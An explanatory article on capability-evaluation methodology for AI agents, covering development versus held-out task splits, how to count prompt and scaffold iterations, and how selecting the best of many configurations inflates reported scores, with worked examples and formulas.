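# Counting Elicitation Iterations on Development and Held-Out Tasks

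## What are development tasks and held-out tasks for?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, score its attempts and report a summary figure, usually the percentage of tasks it solved. Before reporting, they normally reword the model's instructions, give it other tools, change its settings, and score it again. They make these revisions using development tasks. They put held-out tasks aside until the revisions are finished, so that the reported score comes from tasks that played no part in them. The number of rounds of revision can indicate how hard the evaluators tried. But if the reported score comes from the same tasks they used for revision, a high number is a reason to doubt the score, because choosing a score for being high makes it likely to overstate the model's ability.

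A language model on its own only produces text. To do a job of many steps, such as repairing a program or tracking down a fact across several websites, it needs software that shows it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and determines when to stop. That software, together with its prompts and tools, is a scaffold (called a harness in many papers from 2026), and a model working through a scaffold is an agent. A configuration is one complete choice of prompt, scaffold, tools and settings, such as how long the model may reason before it acts. Every score is for a model under a particular configuration.

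How much the configuration matters varies with the model and the benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collect leaderboard figures in which Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under one standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. That difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models under the standardised scaffold. In a more controlled comparison, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder tasks if runs spoiled by a software defect are excluded, and by 14 points if they count as failures. For GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, the gap was 6 points. *Agent Evaluation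 Reliability* (2026) reports a measure of how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, which ranges from 0.852 on one benchmark to 0.151 on another.

Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and having groups of model instances criticise one another's answers. The institute cites research that estimates the benefit as equal to that of five to twenty times more training compute. Some of the benefit comes from fixing trivial faults. In its elicitation guidelines, ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, gives as examples code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions and an agent that submits its answer unchecked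 with plenty of its budget left. If an evaluator counts such failures as a lack of ability, the result mostly measures the scaffold (the software around the model) rather than the model's ability.

### A rise from 40% to 58%

In a hypothetical evaluation of 100 agent tasks, the model solves 40 with the first prompt. The team reads the records of the 60 failures, finds that the agent often stops before testing its work, adds an instruction about testing, and reruns all 100 tasks. After 30 revisions made this way, the best version scores 58%. Counting revisions needs its own rules, since a team may change several things at once.

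Some of the 18-point rise may be real improvement. If the agent used to submit its work untested and now runs tests, it will probably do better on similar tasks too.

It may also contain fixes that fit only these tasks. ARC Evals describes a browsing tool that misreads certain websites. An evaluator can raise the score by writing special code for the sites in these tasks, but the next set of tasks will involve other sites.

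Some of the rise may also be luck. An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, and a new wording may happen to suit a few tasks by chance. If none of the 30 revisions made any real difference, the scores would still scatter around 40%, and the highest, which the team keeps, would be above 40%. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which anyone who tests enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne will eventually find one that appears to have it. How much of the rise is luck depends on how many configurations the team tried and how many tasks it scored them on.

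*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how the software company LangChain raised its coding agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 without changing the model. The team collected records of the runs, used other agents to analyse the errors, changed the scaffold and ran the tasks again. Some of the changes look general, such as a reminder to check the work against the task before stopping. It is less clear whether others are, such as warnings about the remaining time, which the team added because the benchmark has strict time limits. Trivedy notes that real-world coding usually has no such limits. He also warns against changes that overfit to one task, but reports no score on tasks outside the 89, so we can't tell how much of the 13.7-point gain came from general improvements and how much from fitting the scaffold to the benchmark.

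### What a held-out run adds

To learn how much of its own 18-point gain is real, the invented team needs tasks that had no influence on the revisions. Say it has kept a second 100 tasks of the same kind unopened. It freezes the configuration, meaning that nobody may change it any more, and runs both the first prompt and the frozen configuration on the new tasks. The first prompt scores 40% again and the frozen configuration scores 50%, so the team's best estimate of the real improvement is 10 points. The other 8 points came from luck and from fixes that fit only the old tasks. Luck also affects the new scores, but nobody picked the configuration for its score on these tasks, so luck is as likely to lower that score as to raise it.

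Those 8 points are an estimate of selection inflation, which is a chosen configuration's score on the tasks used to choose it minus its expected score on new tasks of the same kind. Hu and Tang (2026) measure nearly the same quantity in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, which studies systems where a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the versions that score better. The final scores were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the system used 16 items to choose, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256 items.

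Hu and Tang distinguish an inflated score from an overstated gain, and the team had to run its first prompt on the new tasks to tell the two apart. Suppose the new tasks had been a little harder, so that the first prompt scored 36% on them and the final version 46%. The final version's development score of 58% would then be 12 points above its held-out score. But the gain on the new tasks would still be 10 points, so the team would still have overstated it by 8. Without the first prompt's score on the new tasks, the team could not tell whether the final version scored lower there because the tasks were harder or because it was over-tuned to the development tasks.

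Rerunning the final version on the original 100 tasks would divide the 8 points further. Suppose it averages 54% over several runs. Then about 4 points came from luck in the one run that the team picked, and about 4 came from a fit to these particular tasks, whether or not anybody intended it. *New Report*, a February 2026 report on evaluation statistics from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. In this example, benchmark accuracy is about 54% and generalized accuracy is about 50%, both lower than the 58% that the team was going to report.

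These figures are rough. With 100 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error of a score is about 5 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), so a held-out score of 50% is compatible with a true rate several points higher or lower. A held-out run removes the bias that comes from choosing, but it leaves ordinary sampling error, which only a larger number of tasks will reduce much.

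The protection also lasts only as long as the held-out tasks stay out of every choice. Suppose the team ends up with four configurations that it likes equally well, runs all four on the held-out tasks and reports the best. It has now used those tasks to choose, and the winner's score is a little inflated again. Evaluators who expect a final choice of this sort can set aside a third group of tasks for it. That makes three sets:

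- The development set holds the tasks on which the team may try, inspect and revise configurations. Some sources call it the tuning set.
- The validation set serves only for choosing among finished configurations.
- The held-out set influences no choice and supplies the reported score.

Machine learning researchers have long known the principle but have mostly not followed it. Hardt's later essay, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, contrasts the statistical advice to lock test sets away with the practice of putting them on the internet for anyone to use as often as they liked. Model rankings still held up surprisingly well and carried over from one image dataset to another, but absolute scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets. These results are more reassuring for someone who wants to know which of two models is better than for an evaluator who has to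 report whether a model can do 58% of the tasks or 50%.

### Contamination is a different problem

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data, so that the model can recall answers it would otherwise have to work out. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval. The model answered it, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typing error from the original. Across all runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. When the researchers marked every leaked example wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models compared. This correction is severe, since the model could surely have solved some of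 those examples unaided.

Contamination puts knowledge of the tasks in the model's weights before the evaluators begin, whereas selection inflation comes from the evaluators fitting the configuration to the tasks. A gap between development and held-out scores can therefore expose over-tuning and still miss contamination. If a model has memorised a whole benchmark and the team splits that benchmark in half, the scores on both halves will be too high by about the same amount, so no gap will appear. Evaluators can seldom rule this out because, as Hardt's essay points out, they do not know what the model saw in training. Over-tuning can also happen without contamination, since a team can write its tasks in private after the model's training ended and still over-tune to them in an afternoon.

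The table sets out which kind of run removes which effect.

| What raises the score | Repeat runs on the same tasks | Held-out tasks from the same benchmark | New tasks, written after the model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | remains | remains | remains |
| Fixes that fit only the development tasks | remain | disappear | disappear |
| Luck in the chosen run | disappears | disappears | disappears |
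| Contamination of the whole benchmark | remains | remains | disappears |

### Too little elicitation and too much tuning

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators. The network's *Best Practice* document names two opposite ways to misjudge a model. One is "underestimating capabilities that the model possesses but does not display under default settings", and the other is "the elicitation process overfitting".

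The first error is easy to make by default. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether the reasoning was on or off. The researchers behind the other articles may have turned it on, but readers cannot tell whether a model failed despite being set up properly. This error is the more worrying one for a safety evaluator, and UK AISI makes avoiding it a priority, because skilled or malicious users may bring out abilities that the evaluators missed.

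To avoid the second error, the Network advises evaluators to revise prompts and settings on different data from the set they report results on, and suggests roughly what share of the tasks to use for each purpose. It calls failure to keep the data separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation", but gives no figures on how common it is. The Network formally excludes evaluations of agents from the guidance, as these raise further questions about scaffolds and reliability, but says its practices apply to many of them.

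A team with only one set of tasks can revise its prompt to avoid underestimating the model, but revising on those same tasks can make it overestimate the model. If the invented team had stopped at its first prompt, it would have reported 40%, about 10 points too low. By revising 30 times, it reports 58%, about 8 points too high. With held-out tasks, it can revise as long as it likes and report 50%. But later revisions may make the agent worse on new tasks. ARC Evals treats a development score far above the test score as a possible sign of overfitting, and recommends that evaluators who suspect it also test an agent "somewhat less fitted to the dev set".

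## What counts as one iteration?

The team that raised its score from 40% to 58% reported 30 revisions, but another team could do the same work and report a dozen or several hundred, depending on what it counted. The most useful unit is a change of configuration followed by a run whose result can influence the next choice. That result can be a score, a transcript (the record of what the agent wrote and did), or just the discovery that the agent crashes on every task. Drafting a prompt and deleting it without running it is not an iteration, because nobody has learned anything from the tasks.

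In this definition, a run is one pass over a set of tasks. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "run" for each execution of a prompt on one input, so a pass over 60 tasks would count as 60 runs.

*Extracting structure–activity relationships from patents with large language models* has an unusually explicit counting rule. The researchers tried a prompt on one patent after another, from easy to hard. If the prompt made no major new kind of error, they used it on the next patent under the same version number. If it failed badly, they analysed the errors and rewrote it, and only then raised the version number by one.

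### Hard cases

A bug fix counts as an iteration if it changes what the model sees or can do. For example, restoring task instructions that the scaffold had been cutting off counts. Repairing the scoring code does not count, but the team should then rescore its earlier configurations so that old and new scores are comparable. Fixes that change the configuration are part of the search because people look hardest for bugs after a disappointing score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers for evaluations that distinguish bug fixes from adjustments and major redesigns. A team that numbers its configurations the same way can show its bug fixes separately instead of leaving them out.

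Rerunning a configuration with a new random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, is not an iteration, even though the score may well differ. The Network points out that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, because of factors such as how the provider batches requests. Averaging scores over several seeds is good practice. But if the team keeps only the seed that scored best, the seed becomes part of the configuration, and every seed the team tried counts as an iteration.

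A sweep of twelve temperatures counts as twelve iterations because the team chooses among twelve scores, even though it makes only one decision. The team should still log the sweep as a batch, because none of the results could influence the other settings. Revisions based on earlier results carry a greater risk of over-tuning.

The same reasoning applies to an automatic optimiser, a program that writes prompts, scores them and keeps the better ones. Every prompt it scores is an iteration, whether or not a person reads it. Readers learn little from a total of 310 iterations if 300 of them came from a program, so the team should report the automatic and manual counts separately and say how many tasks the optimiser used to score each prompt.

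When several people work in parallel on the same tasks, the total is the sum of their iterations. A colleague's losing version counts because the team would have adopted it had it scored higher. The version number on the winning prompt is a poor guide to the total because versions branch, and a prompt labelled version 9 may have twenty abandoned versions on other branches. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes developers who said they often started a new version from an older one or went back to one they had left.

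A rewrite that changes five things is one iteration because it yields one new result. If the team later tests the five changes separately, those tests count as up to five more iterations. Bundling changes like this is common. Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, analysed 1,523 prompt edits from 57 logged sessions at IBM. In 22% of the edits, the user changed several parts of the prompt before running it again, and about one edit in five came with a change of model or settings. One developer in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* saved up small changes for the next evaluation to cut costs.

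A version that the team abandons partway through a run counts as an iteration if the team had seen enough to reject it. It doesn't count if a server failure ended the run before anyone saw a result.

Changes that people make after reading transcripts, without computing a score, also count as iterations, and they may be most of the work. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models and found that they mostly judged a change by looking at a handful of outputs. One described sessions of an hour or two in which three developers sent about 100 queries in total, checked the logs, and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Another said their team could manage a proper human review only about once a month. A count of scored runs would miss nearly all of this work.

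### Three counts from one log

No single number covers all these cases, so a team needs three:

- **Configurations tried** is the number of different configurations that produced any result somebody, or some program, could act on.
- **Scored development runs** is the number of passes over development tasks that produced a score, including repeats and partial passes.
- **Looks at the held-out tasks** is the number of times anyone saw a configuration's results on them, whether scores or transcripts. Running four configurations on the held-out tasks makes four looks.

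The following log is invented. The team has 60 development tasks and 40 held-out tasks.

| Entry | What the team did | New configurations | Scored development runs | Held-out looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the starting configuration | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Fixed a bug that cut off the instructions, and ran again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Repeated that run with four new seeds | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Added an instruction to test the work, tried it on five tasks and read the transcripts without scoring them | 1 | 0 | 0 |
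| 5 | Rewrote the prompt, changing five things | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Ran the new prompt at twelve temperatures, one of them the temperature already in use | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| 7 | Added a search tool, and stopped the run after 25 poor results | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Had two colleagues each try a different planning method | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | Let an optimiser write and score 200 prompts | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 10 | Ran the three best configurations five more times each | 0 | 15 | 0 |
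| 11 | Ran the winner on the held-out tasks, and read the failures | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | Repaired a file-reading fault found in those failures, and ran the development tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | Froze the repaired configuration and ran it on the held-out tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **219** | **238** | **2** |

Every configuration except the starting one came from a change, so the team made 218 iterations. Without the optimiser, the totals are 19 configurations, 38 scored runs and 18 iterations. Counting log entries would give 13 iterations. Reporting only "we iterated on the prompt 18 times" would be defensible, but it would leave out the optimiser's 200 prompts, which are most of the search.

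Testing more configurations makes it more likely that the winner scored highest by luck, but adding scored runs does not necessarily have that effect. The 15 repeats in entry 10 raised the count from 222 to 237, but they made the choice more reliable because the team could compare averages of several runs, where it previously had a single score for most candidates. Luck would have played a larger part if the team had used those 15 runs to test 15 new prompts and taken the highest score.

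After the first of the two looks at the held-out tasks, the team changed the scaffold because of something it had read in the transcripts, so those tasks influenced the final configuration. The score from entry 11 is clean, but it belongs to a configuration that the team no longer uses. The score from entry 13 belongs to the right configuration but may be a little too high. The change was a general repair to file reading, which probably inflated the score very little, but the team can't show that without fresh tasks. Keeping the development and held-out tasks strictly apart would have prevented the problem. The *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, also requires this separation.

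### What to write down each time

For each iteration, the Network asks evaluators to document what they changed, why, and how it affected results. An entry for the bug fix in the invented log might read: "Restored the full task instructions. Transcripts showed the agent missing the last requirement. Solved 29 of 60 tasks, up from 24." The Network also asks for a record of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded, and their reasons for the final choice. It doesn't ask for the total number of iterations, but anyone could count them if every iteration were documented.

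Evaluators should also tag each log to show whether the run was for debugging, development or the final test, and how it relates to other runs. With each log, they should keep the model version, provider, settings and identifier of the exact code used. The Network advises evaluators to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones until they trust the setup, so a project will have many small runs, some of which will show a score. If a team changes its prompt because of a score from one of these runs, that run served as a development run, even if it was tagged as debugging.

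Discarded attempts are the easiest to leave out of the count. Researchers at UK AISI report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments, which also keeps failed configurations on record. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) discuss how researchers who analyse data with language models may keep rewording a prompt until the output supports their hypothesis. They cite the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, who considers it a significant oversight not to report the number and history of unsuccessful prompts.

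Developers seldom keep records this good. Liang, Yang and colleagues interviewed 16 developers, watched eight more at work and surveyed 50. One participant spoke of "hundreds of prompts" to keep track of. Another copied a summary of each change and its results into a spreadsheet by hand, and said that doing this with 100 versions would be "insane". Several wanted to know why they or a colleague had made an earlier change, but only two could retrieve the reason, one from a spreadsheet and one from memory. None of the 72 tools the researchers examined met this need. Software can record the change and the score automatically, but someone has to type in the reason at the time, because they will probably have forgotten it a month later.

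### Published counts

Few evaluation reports state how many times anyone revised the prompt or scaffold. The best evidence on reporting habits comes from software engineering. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 papers from three leading conferences and found that only 46.5% mentioned any refinement of prompts. It found a "number of prompt iterations" in 24 papers, about 8%, but lists this among model settings such as temperature. In some of those papers, the number may therefore count how many times a method prompts the model again during a task, rather than how many times the researchers revised the prompt.

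Korn and colleagues also surveyed reviewers for these conferences. Of the 89 whose answers they analysed, 29% thought it essential for researchers to report how they refined their prompts, and 52% thought it desirable. A paper that leaves this out is therefore unlikely to be rejected for it. Many papers also omit simpler facts. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date the researchers tested the model.

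Some of the clearest examples come from medical research. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, makes clear what counted as an iteration, how many there were and why they ended. The researchers refined their prompts over 15 sequential iterations, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed, and stopped when further changes did little in practice to reduce omissions from the summaries.

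Other papers count iterations in coarser units or not at all. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records, reports three phases of prompt development over two days, with 10 cases in the first phase and 20 in the next. Each phase could contain any number of revisions. *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction* says the researchers stopped revising when the output fully matched their manual results, when it stopped improving, or when they ran out of ideas. *ZPD-SCA* (2025), a benchmark on judging the school level of texts, describes a loop in which two models helped rewrite the prompts after each round of errors, but doesn't give the number of rounds. The paper adds that the aim was a consistent test rather than the highest possible score. That is a fair aim, but readers would still need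 the number of rounds to judge how closely the prompts fit the examples.

### The count as a measure of effort

A count of configurations measures how broadly a team searched. If the team says that a model cannot do a task, it matters whether they tried three configurations or forty. The count is also easy to collect, since standard evaluation software already logs every run. A figure for money spent, by contrast, depends on the provider's prices that month and may be confidential.

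The main weakness of an iteration count is that iterations differ so much in size. In the sessions that Desmond and Brachman studied, users typically spent about half a minute on an edit, and the most common kind of edit was a rewording that left the meaning much the same. About 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one. The sessions averaged 27 edits, with the longest cut off at 50, and half of them lasted no more than 39 minutes. At that pace, 30 revisions of a simple prompt whose output arrives in seconds would take less than an hour, while 30 revisions of an agent scaffold could take weeks.

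Iterations also differ in what people learn from them. Lee and Kahng had 16 participants write instructions for a model that moderates online comments, once with a plain prompt editor and once with a system that suggested difficult test cases, asked why an output was wrong and proposed revisions. Participants saved a similar number of versions with each, averaging 3.88 with the editor and 4.31 with the fuller system. But on 20 separate comments, the model's decisions agreed more closely with participants' own judgments when they had used the fuller system, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.56 for the editor, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comparing only the number of versions would make the effort behind the two groups of prompts look equal. The fuller system also supplied some of the wording, so the difference doesn't come only from better test cases.

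Early iterations tend to help more than late ones. When Lee and Kahng simulated eight rounds of revision, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.7% in the first round and by only 7.1 more points over the next seven.

A high count can mean thorough work or aimless work. One developer in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* gave up on a model after 30 iterations, concluding that it was "trash". That may have been right, but several others in the study admitted to making more or less random changes in the hope that one would fix an error, and 30 such changes would be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The reasons recorded for each iteration help distinguish the two kinds of work. The search was probably serious if the 30 entries address different failures that someone saw in the transcripts, and probably not if they are 30 versions of the same sentence. Some elicitation guidelines therefore base the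 decision to stop on the kinds of failure that remain rather than on a set number of revisions.

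## How much does picking the best of many configurations raise a score by luck?

If a team writes ten configurations, scores each once and reports the highest score, that score will usually be too high, even if the team does nothing improper. The size of the error depends on the number of configurations, the number of tasks, how similarly the configurations behave and how much they differ in true quality. The error is easiest to calculate when the team writes all ten before scoring any, so that no score can influence how another configuration is written.

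*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis. If a company estimates the value of several options without bias and always takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than estimated. Language model researchers often call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the scores of prompts found by automatic search.

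Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the average inflation can never be negative. Call the configuration with the highest score the winner, and the one with the highest true success rate the champion. The winner's score is at least as high as the champion's, and its true rate is at most as high. So the winner's score exceeds its true rate by at least as much as the champion's score exceeds the champion's true rate. The champion's excess averages zero because nobody picked the champion for its score. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or have a particular shape, but it doesn't show how large the inflation is.

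### Equally good configurations

Suppose N configurations would each solve 50% of tasks of this kind in the long run, and we score each one on n tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 10 percentage points for 25 tasks, 5 for 100 and 2.2 for 500.

Since all the configurations are equally good, the one with the luckiest error wins. With enough tasks the errors roughly follow a normal curve, so what matters is how large the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution tends to be. A single draw falls below 1.5 with a probability of 93.3%. Ten independent draws all fall below 1.5 with a probability of 0.933 to the tenth power, which is about 50%. The largest of ten is therefore as likely as not to be above 1.5, and its average is 1.54. For four draws the average is 1.03, and for 100 it is 2.51. This gives:

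expected inflation = √(0.25/n) × expected maximum of N standard normals

| Configurations (N) | Expected maximum | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 5.6 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations. On 100 tasks, the first ten configurations add about 8 points, and the next ninety add about 5 more. For very large N, the expected maximum approaches √(2 ln N), but Hu and Tang warn against using this approximation for small searches because it gives 1.67 for four configurations instead of the correct 1.03.

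The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for choosing the size of a benchmark. By that rule, keeping the table's inflation from ten configurations below 1 point would take about 5,900 tasks (the square of 1.54 × 50), far more than most agent benchmarks have.

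The normal curve is an approximation, since a score on 25 tasks, for example, can only move in steps of 4 points. The exact figure for 100 configurations on 25 tasks is 24.6 points, so the table is off by only half a point even with so few tasks and so many configurations. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove limits that hold for errors of any shape. For four configurations with independent errors of equal size, the inflation cannot exceed 1.22 standard errors, compared with 1.03 under the normal curve. The limits are much looser for long lists of configurations, but for those the table is usually the better guide if scores are averaged over 100 or more tasks, because such averages are close enough to normal.

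The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the invented team whose score rose from 40% to 58%. If none of its 30 revisions had any real effect and their errors were independent, the best would still have scored about 50% on average by luck alone.

### Errors that configurations share

The table is calculated as if each configuration had its own random set of tasks. Teams normally score every configuration on the same tasks, which makes the inflation smaller, because only errors that differ between configurations contribute to the average inflation. If the tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores go up together and no configuration gains an advantage. This shared error can still make the reported score wrong on a particular occasion, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

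Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which a company chooses between two equally valuable options. The estimate of each option's value is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the company will pick an overestimated option. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chance is 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

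If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of r, the part of the error unique to each configuration has a standard deviation of √(1 − r) times the full standard error, and the inflation shrinks by the same factor. A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, because √0.25 = 0.5. With 100 tasks, the inflation falls from 7.7 to 3.8 points for ten configurations and from 12.5 to 6.3 points for 100. The number of tasks needed to keep the inflation from ten configurations within 1 point falls from about 5,900 to about 1,500.

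Two unrelated configurations that each solve half of 100 tasks would disagree on about 50 of them, meaning that one succeeds where the other fails. Two configurations with the same success rate but a correlation of 0.75 would disagree on only 12 or 13. Two wordings of the same prompt may well be that similar, but two scaffolds with different tools probably are not.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect with eight configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The configurations combined two temperatures, prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They recorded each configuration's results on thousands of questions, then drew small samples from those records 20,000 times to simulate a team with only 64 questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge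 and reasoning, the winner's score overstated its true accuracy by an average of 3.5 points. When each configuration answered a different set of eight questions, the average overstatement was 21.4 points. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the averages were 2.1 and 15.1 points.

Correlation explains less than half of that gap. The shared design tests each configuration on 64 questions instead of eight, which takes eight times as many attempts and shrinks the error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The remaining factor of two or more comes partly from shared errors and partly from more precise scores, which let real differences decide the winner. On the shared MMLU-Pro questions, the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.2 points. It would have averaged about 8.5 if the errors had been independent and of the same size, so the correlation between these configurations' errors was probably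 a little over 0.6.

Correlation between entries lowers the inflation. Xu and colleagues prove that, whatever the pattern of correlation, the inflation among equally good entries still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks.

### Configurations that really differ

So far we have assumed that all configurations are equally good, which Smith and Winkler point out is in a sense the worst case. If one configuration is much better than the others, it will usually win regardless of luck, in which case choosing it does not inflate its score.

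Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors. This inflation falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart, according to the correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation. For evaluators, a gap of one standard error (5 points on 100 tasks) therefore removes only about a third of the inflation, rather than the roughly three quarters implied by the original figure.

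A team does not know the true gaps between its configurations, but it may have a rough idea of how widely their quality varies. Hu and Tang's model works from that. It treats the measured gain of each configuration over the one currently in use as the sum of three parts: the configuration's true gain, an error that all the candidates share, and an error of its own. The shared part arises because all the candidates face the same tasks and the same current configuration. In their runs, separate error made up between 44% and 60% of the error variance. The model assumes that the true gains and the errors follow normal curves and are independent of one another. It uses these symbols:

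- **N** is the number of configurations.
- **s** is the standard deviation of true quality across the configurations.
- **e** is the standard deviation of the separate error.
- **κ** is the expected maximum of N standard normals, from the table above.
- **h²** is s² / (s² + e²), the share of the measured variation that reflects true quality.

The winner's advantage over the average configuration is then:

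measured advantage = κ × √(s² + e²)

true advantage = h² × measured advantage

selection inflation = (1 − h²) × measured advantage

The first line repeats the earlier calculation with a spread of √(s² + e²), because the scores now vary for two reasons. The second line is regression to the mean. If only a quarter of the variance between scores comes from true quality, on average only a quarter of the winner's lead does.

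Suppose ten configurations differ in true quality with a spread of 3 points, and each score has an independent error with a spread of 5 points. The scores then have a spread of √(9 + 25) = 5.8 points, and the winner scores about 9.0 points above the average configuration. Because h² is 9/34, or 0.26, only about a quarter of that lead (2.4 points) is a true advantage, and the other 6.6 points are inflation.

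If the team tries 100 configurations under the same conditions, the measured advantage rises to 14.6 points and the true advantage to 3.9. The extra 90 attempts add 1.5 points of real improvement and about 4 points of inflation. That may well be worth the money to a team that wants a good configuration, but it makes the winning score an even poorer estimate of what the model can do. Halving the separate error does more good. With ten configurations and an error of 2.5 points, the true advantage is 3.5 points and the inflation is 2.5.

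The formulas describe the configuration with the highest score, whether or not the team adopts it. If the team adopts a change only when it beats the current configuration, luck can inflate the measured gain from even a single attempt. Hu and Tang consider a change that lowers the true rate by exactly one standard deviation of the error. Such a change would appear to be an improvement about one time in six. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the measured gain in those cases would be about 7.6 points too high.

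The true quality of real configurations does not always follow a normal curve. A few rewrites are very bad, which widens the spread of true quality without making the good ones any better. In Hu and Tang's tests, the normal version of the formula overestimated the winner's true quality in such cases.

Luck inflates the top score less when entries differ in quality or make the same errors, as a public leaderboard shows. Xu and colleagues analysed a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, with 173 scored entries and two leaders tied at 79.2%. If all 173 had been equally good and their errors independent, the top score would have been about 4.9 points too high. Xu and colleagues estimate that it was 0.9 points too high. The inflation is smaller because most entries are too far below the leaders to have won by luck, and those near the top probably succeed and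 fail on many of the same tasks. Even so, 0.9 points is more than the median gain of 0.8 points each time the record was broken in 2025.

Noise also leads to worse choices. In the example with ten configurations, a team with perfect measurements would pick one that is 4.6 points better than average, but with noisy scores it picks one that is only 2.4 points better. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, drew attention to this problem in classical machine learning, where researchers choose a classifier's settings by its score on a limited sample. They argue that even an unbiased score will often lead researchers to the wrong settings if it varies a lot from sample to sample. When they scored a fixed grid of settings on 100 random validation sets, the chosen settings ranged from much too simple to much too complex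 with 64 examples in each set, but clustered around the best ones with 256.

Cawley and Talbot also compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all its inputs with a version that has a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can copy the simple one, so it would never be worse if the settings were chosen perfectly. It got the better selection score on 11 of 13 datasets and the higher test error on 10 of them. On a dataset called heart, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. The computer adjusted these settings step by step instead of picking from a fixed list of configurations, but the cause of the higher error was the same, because having more settings to adjust gave it more ways to fit the noise in the selection score.

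### Task-sampling noise and run-to-run noise

The separate error has two sources, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which tasks were drawn, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same task. Their variances add up to the total variance.

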